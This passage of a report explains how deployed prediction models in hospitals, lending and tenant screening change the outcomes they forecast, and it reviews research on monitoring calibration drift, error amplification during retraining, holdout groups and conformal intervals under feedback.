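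In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real data to measure how much this matters. Of 2,497 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, 1,429 (57 percent) had no usable outcome because doctors had limited their treatment or another fatal problem, such as organ failure, had intervened. For each of these patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery if life support had continued.

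Models with a similar AUC on patients with known outcomes could give quite different forecasts for patients whose outcomes were unknown. The researchers' own model was generally less accurate on the known outcomes when it agreed more closely with the experts. A hospital that chose a model by the usual AUC would miss these differences in forecasts for the patients for whom the forecast matters most.

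Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates are not facts, and the experts may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment. The same problem would arise if researchers asked property managers whether refused applicants would have paid. A manager who has always refused people with eviction filings has little experience of whether such tenants pay.

### Beyond two groups and a fixed rule

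Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than most real ones. It doesn't include models with many features, rules without a fixed threshold, or hospitals that already treated some patients differently from others, which they leave for later work. They also don't recommend their table as a test for new models. The table assumes that nothing else affected outcomes, so a new drug introduced at the same time as the model could make a harmful rule look beneficial.

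The calibration theorem gives less protection when there are more features. Suppose 100 patients share a forecast of 50 percent survival, but 50 of them have a trait the model ignores. When doctors stop the treatment, survival falls from 50 to 30 percent among those with the trait and rises from 50 to 70 percent among the rest, whom the treatment had been harming. Average survival is still 50 percent, so the model stays calibrated even though 10 patients with the trait died who would have lived with treatment.

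Real doctors also don't follow a model automatically. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate three steps that the simple rule combines: whether the doctor considers the recommendation, what the doctor decides, and whether the patient gets the treatment. They argue that overall compliance rates aren't enough to predict the effect on patients.

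In the two-group example, suppose the treatment saves 20 of the 100 patients in the first group and harms none. If doctors overrode the model for exactly those 20, survival would stay at 50 percent and the model would do no harm. If they overrode it just as often, but for 20 patients chosen at random, they would save only about four, and survival would be about 34 percent.

Letting people use their judgment doesn't guarantee a good result, though. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational doctor who uses each forecast to update beliefs about how well a treatment works. For example, a model might forecast that a cancer patient will live two months. Heavy treatment may seem worth trying if the doctor thinks the model learned from patients who got little treatment, but comfort care seems better if the doctor thinks those patients already had the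 heaviest treatment. In the simulations, one mistaken belief of this kind could lead to worse outcomes than having no model, even when the model had the right form for the data. In other simulated settings, the forecasts helped.

Accuracy is a better guide when a prediction can't change the label. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that helps radiologists diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. The prediction doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia at the time of the X-ray, and doctors can often find out later whether the diagnosis was right. If a hospital has already run a randomized trial of one model, the researchers can estimate a range for patient outcomes with a newer one without another trial. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never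 leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Hospitals can partly test this assumption with the trial data, but it would fail if a radiologist distrusted the model and did the opposite of what it suggested.

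## How can a monitor detect changes that the model itself causes?

A monitor is a routine check on a deployed model. Staff compare forecasts with outcomes as they arrive, and a large enough gap triggers an alarm. The difficulty is that the same gap can have several causes. Suppose a screening model forecasts that 15 percent of the tenants in one score band will fail to pay, but only 9 percent do. At least four explanations fit the vendor's file equally well:

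| Why the recorded rate is 9 percent | What would reveal it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords saw the scores and offered payment plans | Similar tenants whose landlords saw no score still fail at 15 percent | Keep the model and the plans |
| Wages rose across the city | The rate fell just as much where landlords saw no score | Retrain |
| Landlords stopped reporting small debts | Rent ledgers show no improvement | Correct the records |
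| The forecast was always too high | Older data also show 9 percent | Fix the model |

Most of the evidence in the middle column comes from outside the vendor's file, so a better statistic alone won't solve the problem. Real drift also usually lacks a label naming its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) therefore classifies drift by cause and provides a simulator that produces each kind, so researchers can test monitors on drift whose cause they know.

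Even a correct alarm isn't always a reason to retrain. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) describes a case where labels become noisier but the best decision rule stays the same. For example, if a court's files started to mix up tenants' names more often, a monitor could correctly detect the change, but retraining on the new files could make the model worse.

### Watching only untreated patients

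Hospitals face this problem when a model forecasts how patients will do under standard care and doctors then give extra treatment to those at high risk. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* why a monitor can raise false alarms if it checks the forecasts only against patients who got standard care, even though the extra treatment didn't alter those patients' outcomes.

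Suppose a model correctly forecasts a 40 percent risk for 100 patients and a 10 percent risk for another 100. It predicts an event only when the risk is above 50 percent, so every event counts as an error. At first, doctors treat half of the high-risk group. The 150 untreated patients have 30 events, an error rate of 20 percent. Then the doctors lose confidence in the model and stop treating anyone. Now 50 of 200 untreated patients have an event, and the error rate is 25 percent, although neither the patients nor the model changed.

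The solution is to check each group of patients with the same forecast separately. In both periods, 40 percent of untreated patients in the first group and 10 percent in the second have an event. Feng and colleagues prove that monitoring calibration this way gives valid results if either of two conditions holds.

One condition is that, among patients with the same forecast and other recorded features, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have done without treatment. This fails if doctors choose whom to treat using signs of risk that aren't in the data. The alternative condition allows such choices, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that, among patients with a 40 percent forecast, doctors always treat the sickest, so only 30 percent of the untreated ones have an event. If that figure later rises to 35 percent, the monitor can still detect a 5-point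 rise in risk, because the 10-point bias cancels out. Developers who keep retraining a model must also set aside separate data for monitoring.

### A chart with moving limits

To detect a change quickly, Feng and colleagues use a cumulative-sum chart (CUSUM). In its simplest form, the chart keeps a running sum of the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast for each untreated patient. A patient with a forecast of 0.2 raises the sum by 0.8 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.2 if it doesn't. If the forecasts are right, these amounts tend to cancel out. If the true risk for such patients has risen to 0.3, the sum grows by 0.1 per patient on average and reaches about 20 after 200 patients. Chance alone would typically move it by about 6.

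Because nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, the software adds up the differences from each possible starting patient to the latest one and plots the largest total, whether positive or negative.

Trying so many starting points makes large totals more likely by chance, so the alarm limit must allow for this. The software simulates many sets of outcomes for the same patients, assuming that nothing has changed, and calculates the chart for each. It sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these charts, such as 10 percent, ever cross it during the monitoring period. The software recalculates the limit as patients arrive to account for their forecasts, since chance swings are larger when forecasts are near 50 percent than when they are near 5 percent. The limit also allows for uncertainty about how well calibrated the model was at the start.

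In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, false alarms were too common when the initial data set was small, but their rate approached the target as the data set grew. Models that developers kept retraining were harder to monitor. In an unchanging population, a simple regression model set off alarms at close to the target rate when the chart measured changes in percentage points. Boosted trees, a more flexible kind of model, set off alarms in 19 percent of runs, because retraining never kept them perfectly calibrated. An alarm can therefore mean that the model is slightly miscalibrated, even if the population hasn't changed.

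Retraining can also delay or prevent an alarm. After a large simulated change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, because the model often recovered first. That is good if the change came from outside, but not if the model's own use caused it, as in the radiotherapy example in the last section.

### When doctors trust the model too much

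Doctors' trust in the forecasts matters because it affects which patients remain untreated. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the forecasts, doctors who treated patients at a rate equal to the forecast risk, and doctors who treated almost everyone above 50 percent risk and almost no one below it. When risks changed at both ends of the scale, the level of trust made little difference to the time before an alarm. When the change was concentrated in high-risk patients, excessive trust caused a much longer delay, because almost all of those patients were treated and very few remained in the monitoring data.

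Suppose 20 high-risk patients arrive each week and the chart needs 100 untreated ones to detect a change. If doctors treat half of the patients, this takes 10 weeks. If they treat 95 percent, it takes 100 weeks. A landlord who refuses every applicant with a low score never sees how any of them would have done as tenants, so the chart can never detect a change in that group.

Clinicians' trust in a model may change as they use it. Feng and colleagues cite research on a sepsis warning system in which clinicians' willingness to engage with alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. If doctors respond to a failing model by relying more on unrecorded signs, the bias is no longer constant. In the worst simulated case, this happened at the same time as the change in risk, and the chart's power to detect the change in risk fell by 30 percent.

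The researchers also tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to forecast nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun around May. By then the anesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and some patients had been ill with COVID-19. The chart couldn't show which of these had caused the change.

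In a second run, the researchers retrained the model after every 10 patients, using 40 percent of the data for training and 60 percent for monitoring. Its AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.63, with no calibration alarm. However, the experiment replayed old records, and no doctor had seen the forecasts. It shows that the chart can detect ordinary drift in real data, but it doesn't test the chart on doctors reacting to a model.

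### Choosing what to track

In 2023, Feng and colleagues used a causal diagram to compare several monitors for the readmission model described in the first section. In the diagram, the patient's features, the model and other influences, such as the model's recent record, affect the decision to schedule a follow-up appointment. The features and the appointment then affect readmission. The model's effect on appointments complicates monitoring because it makes patients with and without appointments differ in risk. If the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities, researchers can correct for that difference without guessing why staff chose each patient.

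They considered three quantities, each with either ordinary or randomized data. Predictive value here means the share of forecasts that come true, calculated separately for "will return" and "won't return" forecasts.

| What the monitor tracks | Needs with ordinary records | Speed in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive value | A study of how staff assign appointments, every patient having some chance of either option, and no unrecorded reasons for the choice | Slower |
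| Predictive value in chosen subgroups | The same, plus a baseline for each subgroup | Faster than the average when the fault lay in a chosen subgroup |
| Whether forecasts are too extreme in any chosen subgroup | No unrecorded reasons for the choice | Usually the fastest of the three |

The first two monitors correct for staff decisions by weighting. If patients of a certain kind have a 10 percent chance of going without an appointment, each one who goes without counts ten times. A few such patients can dominate the result, which makes it noisy. The third monitor compares each forecast directly with the outcome under the option the patient received, so it needs no weights. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because the model may have deteriorated or may have been overconfident in a small group all along.

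In each of 12 simulated settings, the researchers introduced a fault after 500 patients. A monitor that ignored staff decisions detected the fault fastest when it affected everyone, but partly because the monitor's measure had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. In other settings, it was among the slowest.

Randomizing appointments sped up detection when the fault concerned patients with appointments, because more patients then had appointments, but slowed it when the fault concerned patients without them. It made little difference for the third monitor, and the researchers consider that monitor, used with ordinary records, a reasonable choice for this case. However, the simulation assumed that staff had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, and it left out other biases the researchers list, such as staff consulting the model only about difficult patients.

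All of these monitors are designed to remove the effect of the model's use from the evaluation of its forecasts. To find out whether the model is changing people's lives, researchers have to measure that effect instead.

### Switching predictions on purpose

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests for changes caused by the model by replacing some of its predictions with a fixed pattern. For example, a lender could approve applicants with incomes of $30,000 to $40,000 and refuse those with $40,000 to $50,000, then swap which group it approves after every 1,000 applications. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, each group's share of applications should grow while the lender is approving it. A recession might also change who applies, but its effect would be unlikely to reverse at every swap.

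The CheckerBoard method compares the first and last cases in each period and tests whether the changes follow the pattern. It detects changes in who arrives, which differ from changes in how people fare after a prediction.

No real data sets had known model-caused drift, so the researchers added artificial drift to real records. CheckerBoard detected it almost every time in data on water quality and loans, except at the weakest setting. It failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.17 percent of cases were positive. Across experiments, it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without such drift. The researchers call this low, but it is far above the 1 percent significance level they used. The method also failed when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps.

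DDM, a standard drift detector that detects drift from rising error, missed the model-caused drift in every experiment because the feedback did not make the model less accurate and sometimes made it more accurate. ADWIN, a standard detector that tracks changes in the data, usually detected the drift when the model was causing it but could not distinguish it from outside drift.

CheckerBoard worked less well once the model it ran alongside had pushed the data to a stable state, because nothing was changing any more. Hardt's two-update estimate fails for the same reason once a model has settled.

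Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a simpler test for effects on outcomes, which developers can run before training a model. They assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are p₀ and p₁, the minimum number of cases in each group is

N = 3.841 · [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

where 3.841 is the cutoff for a chi-squared test at the 5 percent level. Suppose 10 percent of tenants fail to pay after a favorable prediction and 15 percent after an unfavorable one. The formula gives 336 tenants per group. For a difference between 10 and 11 percent, it gives about 7,200.

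These are low estimates. At the minimum size, the expected difference only just reaches the cutoff, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly twice as many cases, or nearly 700 per group in the first example. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. A null result from a small landlord would be very weak evidence that the predictions have no effect. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone equally, so it could miss harm to one group if a benefit to another offsets it.

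### What past data can reveal

Deliberately wrong predictions can hurt people, so it would be better to learn how predictions affect outcomes from existing records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They ask what outcome a person with given features would have if the prediction were different.

A monitor generally can't detect these changes from past data when the model always gives the same prediction for the same features. If every tenant with an old debt gets a forecast of 30 percent, and 30 percent of them fail to pay, the debt may fully explain that rate, or the forecast may have contributed to it. More data of the same kind won't help, since no tenant with an old debt ever got a different forecast.

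If predictions vary randomly, a monitor can detect the changes they cause by comparing how similar people fared after different predictions. Some systems already have this variation, for instance because developers add noise to protect privacy.

Developers can also isolate the prediction's effect on the outcome if the model is more complex than the feature's own effect. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ, where x is a feature, ŷ is the prediction and β is the effect of the prediction. If the model is a straight line, ŷ = ξx, the outcome is (α + βξ)x, and developers can estimate only the sum α + βξ. If the model also has a curved term, ŷ = γx² + ξx, the outcome includes the term βγx². Developers know γ, so they can calculate β. But this works only if x has no curved effect of its own, which they have to assume.

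A cutoff provides a third way. If a landlord asks for a double deposit below a score of 620, tenants who score 619 and 620 should be nearly alike apart from the deposit, and a jump in missed payments at that point measures the effect of falling below the cutoff. Applying the result to tenants with much lower scores requires assuming that the effect is the same for them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census records with invented effects. They trained a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the first model's prediction. When one of the three conditions held, the second model stayed accurate after the first was replaced, and even a little noise in the first model's predictions was enough. When none held, including the prediction gave worse results than leaving it out, because the second model had learned to copy the old predictions and this didn't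 help once they changed.

The method requires a log of every prediction, which few public data sets include. It also assumes that the model doesn't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Tenant screening violates both assumptions, because a new filing becomes a feature in the next report, and an apartment that one applicant doesn't get goes to another.

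### Honest intervals after retraining settles

A monitor may also need to know how uncertain the forecasts are, which developers commonly calculate with conformal prediction. They measure the model's errors on recent cases, find the size that 90 percent of those errors stay within, and put a margin of that size around each new forecast. About 90 percent of new outcomes should fall within the margin if they come from the same source as the recent cases, but a model that changes its own data breaks this condition.

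*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies whether conformal prediction intervals can be right once retraining has settled. Its measure of feedback, L, is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. The paper proves that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both correct coverage and useful intervals in every such setting.

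The proof uses two cases that look almost identical. In one, the failure rate is always very slightly above the forecast, and in the other it is always very slightly below. Retraining eventually moves the forecast to almost 100 percent in the first case and almost zero in the second, but a limited sample isn't enough to tell which case applies. The only safe prediction is that either outcome may happen, which is uninformative. This is a worst case, and a particular system with strong feedback may still be predictable.

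When L is below 1, reliable intervals are possible but need about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as they would without feedback, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. They need more data because feedback amplifies errors, as Hardt's formula s/(1 − b) shows. At a feedback of 0.9, an error of 1 percentage point in the underlying rate becomes an error of 10 points in the final forecast. Offsetting this requires a tenfold cut in sampling error, which takes 100 times as many cases.

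In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any possible cutoff. Suppose a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points, and at most 30 percent of applicants fall within any tenth of the score range. Then L is 0.2 × (0.3 / 0.1) = 0.6, and the lender needs about six times as much data.

Developers should freeze the final model before measuring its errors on fresh data. If that model is a distance ε from the stable one, coverage at the stable point falls below its target by at most Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, a 90 percent interval would cover at least 88 percent of outcomes. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) makes a similar allowance in its confidence regions for the stable model itself.

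Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their method on real credit records with simulated borrower reactions. As the reactions grew stronger, the coverage of ordinary intervals based on old data fell well below 90 percent. Their method's intervals stayed close to 90 percent but were much wider. The guarantee is an average over everyone, so coverage could be far worse for a small group. It also holds whether the stable model is harmful or harmless.

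### A monitor for tenant screening

None of these researchers tested a monitor on tenant screening, so the following design is an inference from their results. It starts with a log of every application:

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Score, date and model version | Comparing outcomes before and after an update |
| What the landlord saw, and the recommendation | Finding out how closely landlords follow the score |
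| Decision, rent, deposit and stated reason | Separating the effect of a refusal from that of a larger deposit |
| Source record: court, case number, date copied and status | Finding duplicates, false matches and outdated cases |

Vendors hold the scores and landlords hold the payment records, so they would have to share data or give both sets to an auditor.

The main outcome should come from outside the court file, for example whether a tenant missed at least two months' rent in the first year. The auditor could then run a cumulative-sum chart for each score band, using data kept separate from the retraining data. Comparing rent ledgers with court files would also show whether scores affect who gets a court record. The vendor could hide scores from a random half of the staff who decide when to sue. If staff who see a poor score sue after 60 of every 100 late payments, and staff who don't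 see it sue after 40 for similar tenants, then showing staff the score is causing some of the court records.

A monitor could separate the model's effect from that of a recession by having some landlords, chosen at random, make their decisions without scores. Suppose missed payments rise from 10 to 14 percent among tenants of landlords who use scores, and from 10 to 12 percent among the other tenants. The scores would then account for about 2 points of the rise, by changing either who gets in or the terms they get. Comparing the payment records of similar tenants on the same terms could help show which.

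The most valuable and most expensive part of the monitoring is a sample of applicants whom the landlord would normally refuse. If 2,000 people a year fall below the cutoff, the landlord could accept 200 of them at random. This only turns refusals into acceptances, which is easier to defend than refusing good applicants at random. If 14 percent of those accepted fail, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that a forecast of 30 percent is badly wrong, but not to show that a forecast of 17 percent is wrong.

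The cost seems manageable for a large owner. At the earlier estimate of $380 in extra expected losses per tenant, 200 acceptances would cost $76,000 a year, or about $1.50 per apartment for an owner with 52,000 apartments. A landlord with four apartments couldn't do this alone, so a vendor would have to pool many small landlords and cover their losses.

The same lottery can be used to measure how refusal affects people. With the applicants' consent, the auditor could ask both the randomly accepted and the refused a year later about their rent, missed payments and living arrangements. Because chance decided who was accepted, a difference between the groups would be an effect of this landlord's refusal. If refusal raised the share missing two months' rent from 10 to 15 percent, about 330 randomly accepted applicants and nine times as many refused ones would usually be enough to detect the increase.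 The study would take less than two years if nearly everyone replied.

Several errors would escape this monitor:

- It would miss people who never apply because they expect a refusal, and tenants who give up a good case to stay out of court.
- An accepted applicant's record would still count against her with every other landlord, so the lottery would understate the harm of a score that the whole market uses.
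- If an accepted applicant takes an apartment that someone else would have had, the monitor would not record what happens to that person.
- One year of follow-up is short for a record that can last seven.
- Small groups could suffer serious harm without producing enough cases for an alarm.
- Landlords may log a false reason for a refusal, and a ledger can contain a charge that the tenant never owed.

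## Which retraining practices keep errors from being locked in?

When a monitor raises an alarm, developers usually retrain the model on recent data. If the model's mistakes have changed those data, retraining can make the mistakes permanent. Several practices can prevent this, but each needs something the developer may not have, such as clean old records or outcomes for refused applicants.

### False alarms that become labels

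An intensive care model might wrongly forecast that a patient will die. Doctors then move the patient to palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to prolong life, and the patient dies. The hospital records the death, so the wrong forecast looks correct, and the next version of the model is trained on that record. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this process error amplification.

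Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with ordinary treatment. If the model raises a false alarm for 10 percent of those 900 and all 90 die as a result, the records contain 190 deaths instead of 100. The next model learns that patients like those 90 tend to die, and it raises more alarms for them.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 to predict death within 48 hours, then updated them every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm produced a false label.

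The models got worse, but a hospital might not notice, because a model judged by the altered labels can seem to hold steady or even improve. The silent trials that hospitals often run first can't reveal the problem either, because staff don't see the forecasts and so can't act on them.

The damage depended partly on the threshold for raising an alarm. The researchers first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed deaths against false alarms. That threshold raised false alarms for 19 percent of survivors. A stricter threshold that raised them for 9 percent had a slightly lower F1 score at first but led to a better average AUC after 2002. The researchers suggest that developers simulate several rounds of updating on old data before they choose a threshold.

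Some evidence also comes from a real system, the Zestimate, the home value estimate published by the real estate website Zillow. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nikhil Malik, which found that the Zestimate amplified errors in house prices, particularly when it had overestimated them.

### Correct alarms that vanish from the data

A correct alarm can also bias the next model, as with the readmission forecasts in the first section. Liley, Emerson and colleagues studied this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). If developers update a risk score without allowing for the treatment it prompted, the new score is miscalibrated because the old one has become one of the causes of the outcome.

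Repeated updates of this kind can settle on a score that matches the risk left after doctors act on it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk of a cardiovascular event is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, the score might settle at 30 percent, because that score leads to a fairly mild treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30 percent. The score is accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than their untreated risk of 50 percent would justify.

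If doctors instead give full treatment to patients who score above 20 percent and none to those who score below, the score keeps swinging between 50 and 10 percent, like the traffic-jam forecasts in the second section.

False alarms make the recorded risk too high, and successful treatment makes it too low. One hospital's records can contain both errors, and Adam and colleagues point out that each error needs a different remedy.

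### Keeping old data and limiting updates

The simplest protection is to keep the data from before deployment. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 clean cases and adds 5,000 a year, of which 10 percent have false labels. After four years, a model retrained on all 30,000 cases learns from 2,000 false labels, or 6.7 percent. If it is retrained on only the latest 10,000 cases, 1,000 of the labels are false, or 10 percent.

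In simulations on hospital and income data, Adam and colleagues found a similar advantage in keeping old data. Frequent updates did no more damage than rare ones when they kept all the data, but did much more when they kept only the most recent cases and the clean original data had dropped out. However, they shuffled the hospital records for this test, which removed real changes over time. Old data may help less if treatments or patients have changed.

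Mixing in labels from people doesn't necessarily prevent bias either. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), Taori and Hashimoto studied models for tasks such as tagging photos. In each round of retraining, they kept all the earlier examples and added new ones, some labeled by people and some by the latest model. The models became more accurate but also more biased, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the updates were working.

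Another option is to make the model less able to learn false labels. Adam and colleagues found that simple models deteriorated much less than large neural networks when the false alarm rate was 20 percent, though at 10 percent there was no clear difference. Restraining a large network also helped, either by penalizing large parameters or by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But without false labels, the largest network eventually did better than the simplest model, so a developer who restrains a model unnecessarily may lose accuracy. The penalty in Hardt's theory has a similar drawback, since it stabilizes retraining by making forecasts too low.

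A developer can also freeze the model. This keeps out new errors but leaves the old ones, and the model gradually goes out of date. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues simulated a population whose risks changed over time. Freezing the score caused increasing harm, but updating it without allowing for treatment increased harm far more. Freezing can therefore be a reasonable temporary measure while developers collect better data.

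### Discarding and reweighting cases

Adam and colleagues tested three ways to identify false labels so that developers could delete them. One discarded cases in which the model had raised an alarm with little confidence, and the other two measured how much each case helped or hurt the model's accuracy on trusted data. On a set of 1,000 loans, none did better than chance at finding the labels that false alarms had changed. Such errors are hard to find because they follow the model's own pattern, unlike random typing mistakes.

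A cruder method worked best on the hospital records. The researchers dropped every new case in which the model had predicted death, so no false alarm could enter the training data. This also removes the evidence that an alarm was false. If the first model wrongly flags a group of patients and some of them survive, the next model's training data will not include those survivors.

The second-best method, which requires a trusted set of examples, gave less weight to cases that pulled the model away from that set. When there was no feedback, it did worse than ordinary retraining because it slowed learning from new data.

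Reweighting can also correct for missing cases. If a case had probability p of entering the data, the developer gives it a weight of 1/p. Suppose a lender accepts all 900 applicants with good scores and a random 100 of the 1,000 with poor scores. Each of those 100 then counts ten times, so they represent all 1,000 applicants with poor scores.

The large weights reduce precision. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 1,900²/10,900, or about 331. With 1,000 loans on file, the lender can estimate the overall default rate only about as precisely as it could with 331 loans drawn evenly from all applicants.

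A lottery like this one avoids both unrecorded reasons for a decision and groups with no chance of acceptance, the two problems described earlier. Without one, a group can also lose its chance gradually. Fybish and Susnjak describe loops in which a group shrinks in the training data each round until it disappears, leaving the developer no cases to reweight.

### Checking labels independently

Adam and colleagues found that correcting labels can protect a model better than raising fewer alarms. They compared two models that started with about the same number of false labels. One had a 20 percent false alarm rate, but they prevented a random half of its false labels. The other had a stricter threshold and a 10 percent false alarm rate. The first model did considerably better over time. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random checks also catch some of those in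 which the model was most confident.

The checker must be able to find out the truth without relying on the model. This is possible when checking whether a patient needed a diagnostic test, but nobody can determine afterward whether a patient who died in palliative care would otherwise have survived. For such cases, Adam and colleagues suggest recording the doctor's opinion before and immediately after the doctor sees the forecast. Developers could then leave out cases in which the forecast seems unreliable. To avoid disrupting care, hospitals would record these opinions only for a random sample of patients.

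Even a small audit can help, because it provides an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 10 percent of cases that should have a negative label have a positive one. A group with a true risk of 20 percent will then appear to have a risk of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28 percent

Developers can build this conversion into training, so that a forecast of 20 percent counts as a good match for a recorded rate of 28 percent. This method, from the economist Jerry Hausman and colleagues, takes little compute and made the models more stable in the simulations, though it helped less on the income data than on the hospital records. It assumes the same error rate for everyone, but false alarms are concentrated among people with high scores, so the correction will be too small for them and too large for others.

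### Keeping a holdout group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a random group of people and training the next model only on them. Doctors treat this holdout group as they would if the score didn't exist, so the group's outcomes reflect the risk without the score's influence. People who had a score but got no extra treatment can't replace the holdout group, because doctors chose who would get none.

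A larger holdout group makes the next model more accurate, but more people go without the current one. If N is the number of people and n is the number held out, the total expected cost is

cost(n) = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost (for example, the number of heart attacks) for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. As n grows, the total falls at first and then rises, because each additional training case usually helps less than the one before.

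In a made-up example with 100,000 patients, 5 percent have a heart attack without the score. A perfect score would reduce this to 4 percent, and a score trained on n people reduces it to 4 percent plus 10/n.

| People held out | Heart attacks among them | Heart attacks among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4,410 | 4,510 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3,690 | 4,190 |
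| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,010 | 4,510 |

The best group size is 10,000 people. A group that is 8,000 people too small is as bad as one that is 40,000 too large, which illustrates the researchers' advice to err on the large side. With 1,000 people, the new score is no better than having none.

Here k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, so setting the derivative to zero gives a best holdout size equal to the square root of aN/(k₁ − c). Four times as many patients would therefore require a holdout group only twice as large, or 5 percent of patients instead of 10. The formula also implies that the group should be larger when the score helps less, because people lose less by going without it.

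Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated a best holdout size of 10,271, or 2.6 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A method with fewer assumptions gave 13,313. The two sizes led to almost the same expected number of cases, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size seems to matter little. The researchers didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more data.

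A more general proof also favors holdout groups. Its assumptions include that risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score prevents more harm. If developers use a holdout group and update the score more often as the population grows, the extra harm from an imperfect score grows more slowly than the population. If they freeze the score, or update it without allowing for treatment, that harm grows at least in proportion to the population.

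The ethical objection is that women in the holdout group, who are treated without a score, would get less well-targeted treatment for the benefit of later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. This is a good argument about total harm, but it doesn't settle whether one patient may bear a risk for others. The researchers accept that if even one person going without a score is unacceptable, developers must use a worse score. A holdout group is easier to justify for minor conditions, such as tooth decay, where ordinary care already works well.

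A holdout group can also stop being a true comparison, because doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn which features matter and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. One solution is to have separate doctors treat the holdout group. Even then, the group only shows outcomes without this particular score, since other hospital software may affect those outcomes.

### Loosening a threshold in small steps

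In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) leave the model unchanged and adjust only the threshold for acting on its predictions. In their lending example, the lender starts by sending every application to a human reviewer, so the model can't approve a bad one. The lender then expands automatic approval in small steps, using data from each step to decide how far to go next.

To test a new threshold, the lender adds three numbers: the loss the threshold would have caused in the current data, a margin for sampling error, and a margin for how applicants might react. The reaction margin is the size of the change in threshold multiplied by τ, an upper limit on how strongly the loss responds to the threshold. The lender makes the largest change that keeps the sum within a chosen limit.

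Suppose the limit is 0.10, the sampling margin is 0.02, τ is 0.5, and the current threshold is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would have caused a loss of 0.02. Adding the margin and τ times the change in threshold gives 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.09, so the step is allowed. Lowering it to 0.8 would have caused a loss of 0.04, and the sum would be 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.16, which is over the limit. After moving to 0.9, the lender collects new data that include applicants' actual reactions, then repeats the calculation. The process stops when the next step would be very small.

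Li and colleagues proved that, with a probability the lender chooses, every threshold along the way keeps the loss within the limit and the last one brings it close to the limit. They tested the method on real credit records, with 2,000 cases per round and simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 when that was enough for approval. The loss stayed within the limit when τ was large enough, and also for some smaller values, but larger values required more rounds. The limit of 0.3 was loose, because half of the applicants in the data had a serious delinquency and up to 60 percent of that half could be approved automatically without exceeding it.

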